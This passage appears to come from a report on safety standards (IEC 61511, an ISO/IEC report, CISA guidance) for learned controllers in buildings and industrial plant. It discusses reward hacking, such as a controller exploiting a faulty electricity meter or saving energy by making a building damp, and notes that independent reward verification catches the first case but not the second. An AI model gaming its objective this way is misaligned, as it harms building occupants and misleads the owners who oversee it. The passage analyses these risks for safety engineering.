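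IEC 61511 requires engineers to assess hazards and risks before they specify the safety system. This makes them look for missing hazards, but the purpose is to identify what the safety system must prevent, not everything the learned controller's objective leaves out.

The ISO/IEC report notes that AI projects can start from vague goals, which makes safety harder to demonstrate. It suggests an extremely detailed specification, training data that cover the whole environment, or both. Relying on a detailed specification has limits, because the facility managers in the chiller trial could not list all their rules in advance. Relying on training data does not help if the data omit humidity.

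The report also discusses reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. One of the report's remedies is an independent system that verifies the AI system's reported rewards. This would expose a controller that exploits a faulty electricity meter, but not one that saves energy by making a building damp, because those savings are real.

CISA and its partners ask owners to verify continuously that AI systems meet the organisation's objectives. Their example is a system that predicts generator failures, with targets of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improving equipment effectiveness by 10%. It lists operations staff, maintenance staff and equipment owners as stakeholders, which gives them a chance to object to those targets. For a setpoint controller, owners could also include people downstream of the unit and outside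 the site, and ask them what could get worse even if every targeted measure improved.
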